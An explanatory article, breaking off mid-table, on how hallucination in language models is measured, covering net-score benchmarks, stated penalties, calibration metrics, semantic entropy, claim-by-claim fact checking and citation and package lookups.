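Scores rose quickly. Soon after the launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was about 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's, so it was wrong on about 40% of the questions. Grok 4 was wrong on almost the same share, so the whole improvement came from more correct answers. By early September 2026, the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded was 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

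A model's net score and hallucination rate can rise together. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The increase in correct answers must therefore have exceeded any increase in wrong ones by 7 points. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 1.8% more of the questions than Fable 5 and wrong on about 1.8% more, so its net score was unchanged.

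In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Most models score lower on it for that reason alone, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Fable 5.1 is an exception, scoring 46 on the new version and about 43 on the old.

The net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. According to the benchmark's results page, in early November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so it was wrong on 22% of all questions (68 − 46), or about 69% of the questions it did not get right.

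Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader by net score, has a hallucination rate of 11% on the page. If its accuracy is x, then x − 0.11(1 − x) = 0.54, so x is about 59%. The model was wrong on about 5% of all questions, and it declined or gave a partly correct answer on the remaining 36% or so. Compared with Fable 5.1, it gave about nine fewer right answers per hundred questions and about 17 fewer wrong ones.

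Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was not among the three highest, so its accuracy was at most about 48%.

Small differences between scores mean little. In ten repeated runs on a sample of models, Jackson and colleagues found a standard deviation below 0.005 in the net score. They probably used a scale from −1 to 1, so this would be less than half a point on the published scale. Chance could therefore explain a gap of one point but not a gap of eight.

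Leakage of the public questions into training data does not seem to have inflated scores. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991), and the average was 0.2 points lower on the public ones.

Some of the scores also include answers from more than one model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's software could redirect messages to Claude Opus 4.8 when its safety checks flagged them. It did so in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The November tests of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also allowed this kind of fallback.

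### Stating the penalty in the question

In most tests with a penalty for wrong answers, the examiner applies it afterwards and doesn't mention it in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the question itself includes the marking scheme. For a penalty of 1, the examiner could add that a wrong answer loses a point and that the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, the examiner tells the model to make its best guess.

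With an instruction to guess in each question, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the time and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini under the same instruction. GPT-5-mini could therefore answer slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini, and had scored lower because it declined more often. Declining had still been sensible, because the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points while its accuracy rose by only about 6, so roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was right.

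The main experiment tested whether an open rubric would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method is a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

In February 2026 the researchers ran the SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without the check. They used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The table shows points per 100 questions for penalties of 0 and 1. Each cell gives the score without the check, then the score with it.

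| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per 100 questions, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties.

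Stating the penalty raised scores even without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. The models also declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, with one exception.

But the models did not decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than nine in ten of a model's answers were right, although it had been told to answer only when more than 90% confident. A hospital could not have relied on these models to follow such an instruction.

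The results support penalizing wrong answers more clearly than they support telling models about the penalty. At a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score even when the question did not mention the rule. Stating the penalty does help reconcile caution with accuracy, since the same model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline when they do. The gain at zero penalty also comes from a different procedure. Declining could not help the models there, so the researchers had each one pick the better of its two answers, which improved accuracy by only one or two points.

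Kalai and colleagues call the experiment "stylized" and do not present it as a controlled comparison between models, because they used default settings and did not equalize costs. SimpleQA tests general knowledge, so an open-rubric version of a specialist benchmark might give different results.

### Objections to the scores

A model that declined every question would be useless, but its net score of 0 would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models at launch, ahead of GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues reply that no model behaved this way. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%.

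They suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always declined would still score 0. This would separate the two models, but it would also encourage guessing, because a guess would raise the expected score if it had more than a 33% chance of being right, down from 50%. A score of 0 for constant refusal is defensible anyway, because under the current penalty a model with a negative score gives more wrong answers than right ones, and a user who can't tell them apart may be better off with no answer.

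The objection is stronger against the hallucination rate, because a model can lower it by declining more questions. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of any model, 1%, though its name indicates that it has only about a billion weights. At the time, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were at the top of Artificial Analysis's other rankings. A very small model is unlikely to know many specialist facts, so MiniCPM5-1B must have declined most of the questions. Its hallucination rate is informative only alongside its accuracy.

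A second objection is that no single penalty fits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and that overstating that limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student. The net score penalizes all these errors equally. It also rewards answering when the chance of being right is only slightly above 50%, which would be reckless for a drug dose.

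The choice of penalty changes which of the current leaders scores higher. At a penalty below about 0.5, Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. At a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable 5.1 would score −130. A brainstorming tool and a dosing reference might therefore need different models. Evaluators could publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers so that each user could apply a penalty that suits the work.

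Open rubrics solve part of the problem by testing several penalties, but people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use in this respect. They also acknowledge that the categories correct, incorrect and declined leave out "I would guess", which may be the most useful reply when a model is 60% sure.

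AA-Omniscience tests recall without search, while many professionals use models that can look things up. A model that can't recall the version of a software package might find it in seconds by searching. Artificial Analysis argues that a model needs knowledge to search well. For example, a model asked about MCP should recognize the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, and not search for "Multi Client Persistence". This is a good reason to measure recall, but the error rate without search is not an estimate of the error rate with search. Estimating the latter requires a separate test in which the model has the tools that its users have.

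A model with search would still need to decline some questions, because some answers, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public, can't be found. Kalai and colleagues argue that a test scored on accuracy will still reward guessing on such questions, however good the search becomes.

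## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A model that is told to answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right needs a good estimate of that likelihood. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and on about 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence.

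A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a model that gets a fifth of its answers right and states 20% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated even though most of its answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that calibration error does not measure hallucination. In their two extreme cases, a model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong and an error of 100% if they are all right. Calibration is also separate from willingness to decline, since a model can correctly state 20% confidence in every answer and never abstain.

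### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right (75%), and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 22 are right (55%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

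The root-mean-square (RMS) version squares each gap before averaging, which gives large gaps more weight, and then takes the square root. For the same answers it is √(0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.05²), or about 0.12.

An ECE of 0.11 can still mean a large loss when wrong answers are heavily penalized. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. The 60 answers given at 90% confidence would score 0 if 90% of them were right, but only 45 are, so they score −90.

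A model can have a low ECE even when users can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. For example, if a second model had the same 67 right and 33 wrong answers but stated 67% confidence for each, its ECE would be 0. Two other measures help. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

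| Measure | 90% or 60% confidence | 67% on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.11 | 0 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.12 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.226 | 0.221 |
| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The second model does better on every measure except AUROC, the only one of the four that depends purely on ranking.

### Three things called confidence

Researchers use "confidence" to mean the percentage a model states, the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, or how certain its wording sounds. These can differ within one answer. A model might write "The half-life is six hours" without hedging and state 95% confidence when asked, even though it assigned the word "six" a probability of only 40%.

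Anyone can ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, but reading word probabilities requires access that some companies don't give. In one method, P(True), researchers show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to the word "True". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares P(True) with stated percentages and with verbal categories, which it converts to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The even spacing is a convenience, so with five categories, the fourth becomes 0.75 whether or not people would take its wording to mean 75%.

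The confidence percentages that small models state can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. The probabilities these models assign to their words separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better. A possible explanation comes from *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that a model's internal activity contains a fairly well-calibrated signal of whether the answer is right, but that the signal behind the stated percentage is almost unrelated to it (their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

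*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) attributes overconfident hallucinations to a mismatch between how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning and how much doubt its wording expresses.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of stated confidence on specialist questions is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026). The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Of these questions, 41% are in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine, and 7% in chemistry. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

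The model is instructed to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, checks the answer against the answer key and extracts the score. If there is no score, o3-mini records 100%, so a model that never gives one is recorded as fully confident in every answer.

In the table, the figures for the first three models come from Phan and colleagues. Those for the other three come from the test's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, with the models identified by Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* as of May 2026. The last column is 100 minus each model's accuracy, which is roughly the error it would have had if it had stated 100% confidence every time.

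| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |

Calibration errors have fallen a good deal, but part of the fall is automatic, because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error was barely lower than if it had claimed certainty every time. The leaderboard, which Scale last updated in September 2026, also lists a model with almost the same accuracy (46.5%) but an error of only 20%, the lowest listed. The most accurate model, at 54.8%, has an error of 39%. Accuracy therefore does not fully determine calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026),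 which tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, likewise found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

Even a low calibration error on HLE can be misleading. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that o3's error was 34%, far below o1's 83%. When they replaced each of o3's confidence scores with a random number from 0 to 100, the error was 36%, so the model's own scores were hardly better than random. o3's error was lower than o1's because its scores were widely spread and averaged 55%, while o1's averaged 93%.

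Han and colleagues then gave the models easy school mathematics problems. The o3 model got 96.7% right but stated only 84% confidence on average, and its calibration error was 24%. When the researchers asked it to explain its confidence score as well as its answer, the error fell to 9%, although the model still didn't explain the score. A published calibration error therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

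The choice of questions also inflates measured calibration error on HLE, because the organizers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions it answers at 90% confidence. A test made up of only the other 10% would show it as 90% confident and always wrong, even though its confidence matches its accuracy in ordinary use. The effect should be weaker for later models, which weren't used to select the questions. Errors in the answer key also inflate the measurement, since a confident right answer counts as overconfidence where the key is wrong. Experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public answers.

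### Confidence in chemistry and mathematics

ChemBench, which Mirza and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, compares models with chemists using a set of more than 2,600 questions. On average, the best models outscored the best chemists in the study, but they failed some basic tasks and were overconfident in their answers. This overconfidence makes it harder for a chemist using such a model to tell which answers are wrong.

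How models compare with chemists depends on the kind of question. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a model can often answer ChemBench's multiple-choice questions by eliminating options, without chemical reasoning. It also notes that the reasoning model o1 scored 64% and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o 61%, a small gap for a test meant to measure reasoning. *ChemInsight* (2026), another benchmark, describes models as still weaker than human experts on chemistry tasks.

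Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's confidence on unsolved mathematics problems. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each in August 2026 and then worked on them until September 1. After removing conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, the researchers had 87 left. The model had given these an average chance of 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10.3%), all with computer-checked proofs.

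The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time. However, its AUROC was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the model's estimates to decide which conjectures to start with, but not to predict how many proofs to expect.

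Selection probably makes the model look worse here too. The model chose conjectures it thought it could solve, so the list would tend to include more of those whose difficulty it had underestimated. Predicting success before starting work is also harder than judging a finished answer. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a full proof.

### Semantic entropy

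A program can also estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it, by having the model answer a question several times and checking whether the answers agree. The two-answer consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested is a simple version. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a fuller one in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

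The program first collects several answers to the same question, ten in the main experiments, with enough randomness for them to differ. A language model then compares the answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Finally, the program computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out they are:

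SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c

In the simplest version, p_c is the share of answers in group c. The full version uses the model's word probabilities, but the simple one works about as well and needs only the text of the answers.

Suppose a model is asked ten times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, six times, KRAS G12D three times, and KRAS G12V once. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, about 2.30. If the answers weren't grouped by meaning, ten different wordings of the right answer would also give 2.30.

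Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, including one from the life sciences. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). The grouping can go wrong. One model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", and the program flagged a correct answer because it had put these in separate groups.

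The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that persist however the question is reworded, which is almost the opposite. A method that detects the first kind would miss many errors of the second kind.

### When every answer repeats the same mistake

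Air flowing over the top of an aircraft's wing usually reaches the back edge before the air flowing underneath, and nothing makes the two streams arrive together. Some textbooks wrongly explain lift by saying that the air on top has farther to go over the curved surface and must speed up to meet the air below at the back edge. Suppose a model has learned this wrong explanation and gives it ten times out of ten. All the answers fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a correct answer that the model gives every time.

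Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that come from misconceptions in the training data. Entropy measures how likely one answer is compared with the model's other possible answers. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that this likelihood matches the probability of being right only if the model learned from data that represent the world accurately.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that four models had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. Semantic entropy distinguished the other errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse.

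The researchers chose these errors because the answers agreed, so a method based on disagreement was bound to fail on them. Other methods also got worse, which is more informative. P(True) scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent errors. Probes, which are small programs trained to predict errors from a model's internal activity, scored 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same set of questions. In a comparison of nine models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions but about as many self-consistent ones. If that pattern holds for newer systems, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that checking for agreement can't detect.

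Later studies also found confident errors that uncertainty measures miss, though mostly in small models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines answers that models had given a probability of at least 95%. Agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of probabilities over possible next words did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that in long answers, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on later fabrications than on the first, apparently because models build consistently on details they have already invented.

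A model can repeat a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents cases in which models did this with high certainty. Reducing the randomness of sampling produced more of these cases, so low entropy depends partly on the sampling settings.

Good calibration would not expose the mistake about lift either. Calibration describes groups of answers, and a well-calibrated model is still wrong on 5% of the answers it gives at 95% confidence. The mistake about lift could be one of those, with the same confidence score as the correct answers.

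A second model can help catch an error if it has not learned the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues added a probe of a second model's internal activity, which raised the AUROCs on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. But their questions covered trivia and general science. Two models that learned aerodynamics from the same textbooks are more likely to share the mistake about lift, and catching it would then require a reliable outside source.

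## Checking long answers claim by claim

Comparing an answer with an outside source can expose an error that a model repeats every time. A person or a program can check a name or a date with one lookup. A page about a cancer drug, however, may contain forty statements, some right and some wrong, and a single mark of correct or incorrect would describe it badly. Researchers therefore usually split a long answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement, and mark them separately.

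### From an answer to a percentage

Suppose a model writes: "Sotorasib, which US regulators approved in 2021, is a tablet for non-small-cell lung cancer. It blocks the mutant protein KRAS G12D." First, a language model splits this into four atomic claims: US regulators approved sotorasib in 2021, sotorasib is a tablet, sotorasib treats non-small-cell lung cancer, and sotorasib blocks KRAS G12D. Each claim must name the drug instead of using "it", because the program checks each claim without the rest of the answer.

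Next, the program searches for evidence on each claim, either in a fixed collection of documents or on the web. A model labels each claim as supported or unsupported by the results. The program then divides the number of supported claims by the total to get the answer's precision. Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, so the evidence supports three of the four claims, and the precision is 75%.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established this method in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies and checked every claim against Wikipedia. Human checkers found that Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. The researchers then built a program to do the checking, and its scores came within about two percentage points of the human ones.

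Wikipedia works for checking biographies of well-known people but has much less on rotor noise or drug interactions. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, used Google instead. Their program, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), writes a search query for a claim and uses the results to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

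Both programs try to check nearly every sentence, including advice and opinions that no search could confirm. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changes the splitting step to extract only claims that evidence could verify. Otherwise, unverifiable sentences would count as unsupported, and a model that gave more advice would seem to make more errors.

SAFE's search step still had a weakness because, as Fan and colleagues point out, the search service it uses returns only short snippets of web pages. In one case, a model had cited a review article for a claim about how leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle, would affect a rare decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the review only in general terms, although the full text discusses that decay. A vague phrase in a snippet can also seem to confirm a false claim. Evidence in a specialist paper is often in a table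 or a footnote, so a program that checks specialist answers needs to open the document.

### Giving credit for saying more

Measuring precision alone favors short, uninformative answers. A model that replied only "Sotorasib is a cancer drug" would score 100%, higher than a model that wrote a full page with one mistake.

Wei and colleagues corrected for this with a measure called F1@K, where K is the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want. If an answer contains S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then:

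Precision = S / (S + N)

Recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is 0 if no claim is supported. The table compares an answer with four claims, all supported, to an answer with 40 claims, 34 of them supported.

| Measure | Short answer (4 of 4) | Long answer (34 of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 85% |
| F1 with K = 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
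| F1 with K = 20 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| F1 with K = 64 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

The short answer scores higher only if the reader wants just a few facts. The choice of K therefore depends on a judgment about the reader, as does the penalty for a wrong answer in the net score. Wei and colleagues reported results for K = 64 and K = 178, and Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of question.

This recall measure counts any supported claim, so it doesn't detect omissions such as the calibration details missing from the NASA study's microphone answer. An answer could reach K = 20 with true statements about the microphone's casing and history but omit the calibration details.

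### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A low error rate per claim can still mean that most answers contain an error. If each claim independently has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. At a 5% error rate per claim, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing an error.

| Share of claims that are wrong | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
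|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Errors are seldom independent, though. A model that misreads an acronym, as Mixtral did with BVI, may get the whole answer wrong and the next one right. If 5% of claims are wrong, the share of 20-claim answers with an error could range from 5%, if all the errors fell in answers that were entirely wrong, to 100%, if every answer had exactly one.

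OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports results in both units for the same answers. ChatGPT models wrote these answers to real users' questions, with access to the web.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
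| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3's error rate was 2.8 times that of gpt-5-thinking when counted by claims and 4.6 times when counted by responses. Which model was worst also depends on the unit, since GPT-4o made slightly more incorrect claims than o3 but gave fewer responses with a major incorrect claim.

If gpt-5-thinking's errors had been independent of one another, about 29% of its responses would have contained an incorrect claim, but only 4.8% contained a major one. Most of the wrong claims may have been minor, or they may have been concentrated in a few responses. OpenAI's figures are consistent with either explanation.

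### Looking up a name in a registry

Some claims can be verified without reading evidence. If an answer cites a paper or tells the user to install a software package, the standard check for fabrication is to have a program look up the name in a registry.

The usual registry for scholarly articles is Crossref, where publishers record each article's title, authors, journal, pages and DOI, a permanent identifier. The program looks up the DOI, or searches for the title if there is no DOI, and compares the record with the citation. It may find no record, a record for a different article, or a record for the right article that shows the citation has a wrong author or year. The last two cases are common enough that checking the DOI alone isn't sufficient.

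A missing record doesn't prove that a work was invented, because Crossref doesn't cover court decisions and has gaps in its coverage of older books and reports. The program also needs a rule for small mismatches. In one case that Fan and colleagues describe, a model cited a physics education article as pages 637–644. The publisher's record ends at page 645, so an automatic judge rejected the reference, while a human annotator accepted it. Counting that mismatch as a fabrication would treat a one-page error the same as an invented court case, and some invented cases have reached real court filings.

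Software is easier to check because the main package indexes are complete lists. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. They compared every package the models recommended with the indexes for the two languages. Of about 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% named a package that did not exist. The average was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for models with published weights. The models came out before 2025, so these rates are historical.

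The researchers then repeated a sample of the prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases, the same name came back every time. Checking whether a model's answers agree would miss those errors, but looking up the name in the package registry catches them, unless somebody has since published a package under that name.

A registry of packages also can't show whether a function inside a package exists. Fan and colleagues give the example of a call to "read_jsonl", a function that doesn't exist in the real Python package pandas. In their tests, invented function calls outnumbered invented packages and installation commands. They suggest that function names, like paper titles, appear all over the web, while the details of how a function behaves usually appear only in the full source text.

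### Real citations that do not support the claim

Citations have the same problem, since a lookup will pass any reference to a real work, even if the model misdescribes it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in commercial legal research tools, which retrieve real cases and statutes and link to them in their answers. LexisNexis had advertised its linked legal citations as hallucination-free.

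Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three such tools, and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and separately as grounded, ungrounded or misgrounded. A grounded answer cites sources that support its main claims, an ungrounded answer cites no sources for them, and a misgrounded answer cites a source that does not support the claim. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

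By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33% and GPT-4 in 43%. In one answer, the Westlaw tool cited the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure for a statement they do not contain. The rules are real, so a lawyer would have to read them to find the error.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at the same rate, but Lexis+ AI gave accurate, grounded answers to 65% of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI left more than 60% incomplete, either by refusing to answer or by giving no support, so it had fewer chances to hallucinate. The tests took place in 2024 and the tools have changed since, so these percentages may not describe the current products. Newer tests still include misgrounding in their marking.

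### How HALLUHARD works

HALLUHARD, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, checks whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. One reason for building it was that older tests had become so easy that they could no longer separate the leading models. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 1.1% and 1.4% of its claims wrong on the two halves of LongFact, the question set that Wei and colleagues made for SAFE, and 3.7% wrong on the FActScore biographies, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With web access, all three rates were 1% or less, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

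HALLUHARD has 950 opening questions. Of the 250 legal ones, 200 come from the set that Magesh and colleagues used, and a language model wrote the other 50 in the style of past California bar exams. One legal question asks whether a witness at a mechanic's trial for assaulting a nurse may testify that the mechanic spoke, the night before the alleged assault, of going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away.

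GPT-5-mini wrote 250 research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Fan and colleagues chose older papers because these were probably in the models' training data. Half the papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30, so the set covers both famous and niche work. GPT-5-mini also wrote 250 medical questions from clinical guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those from NICE, which issues them for England. The remaining 200 questions are about code in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

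Each question starts a conversation. After the tested model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a natural follow-up question. This happens twice, so the tested model gives three answers. Every question outside coding includes an instruction to cite a source in the text for each factual claim. The conversation history stays in the tested model's context throughout, including the model's own mistakes.

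The marking then runs in stages:

1. An extractor picks out claims that come with a citation. It skips hedged statements and references with no claim attached.
2. A planner writes a search query, gets five results and can open up to two web pages and a PDF. It decides whether the evidence is enough or whether to search again, up to five times.
3. The program cuts the documents into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, about 1,500 words in all.
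4. GPT-5-mini judges whether the reference exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model with free access to the web takes over.

A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not exist or does not support the claim. For example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time, so the claim counted as a hallucination.

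To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the questions in each of the three fields with citations. They drew five claims at random from each answer, which gives at most 1,500 claims per model and field. They argue that the fixed sample also keeps a model from improving its score by writing less. It stops long answers from dominating the average, but a model that made only five safe claims per answer would still get an excellent score, because the benchmark doesn't measure recall.

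For code, the judge reads the whole response rather than checking each claim separately, because a function that no documentation mentions may have been defined a few lines earlier in the same answer. It marks the response as hallucinated if it finds even one invented package, installation command or function call. Each model gave 600 coding responses.

### Results by model and field

The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% for the same model without search. The table shows ten of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested, all of them models from August to December 2025.

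| Configuration | Legal (claims) | Research (claims) | Medical (claims) | Coding (responses) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
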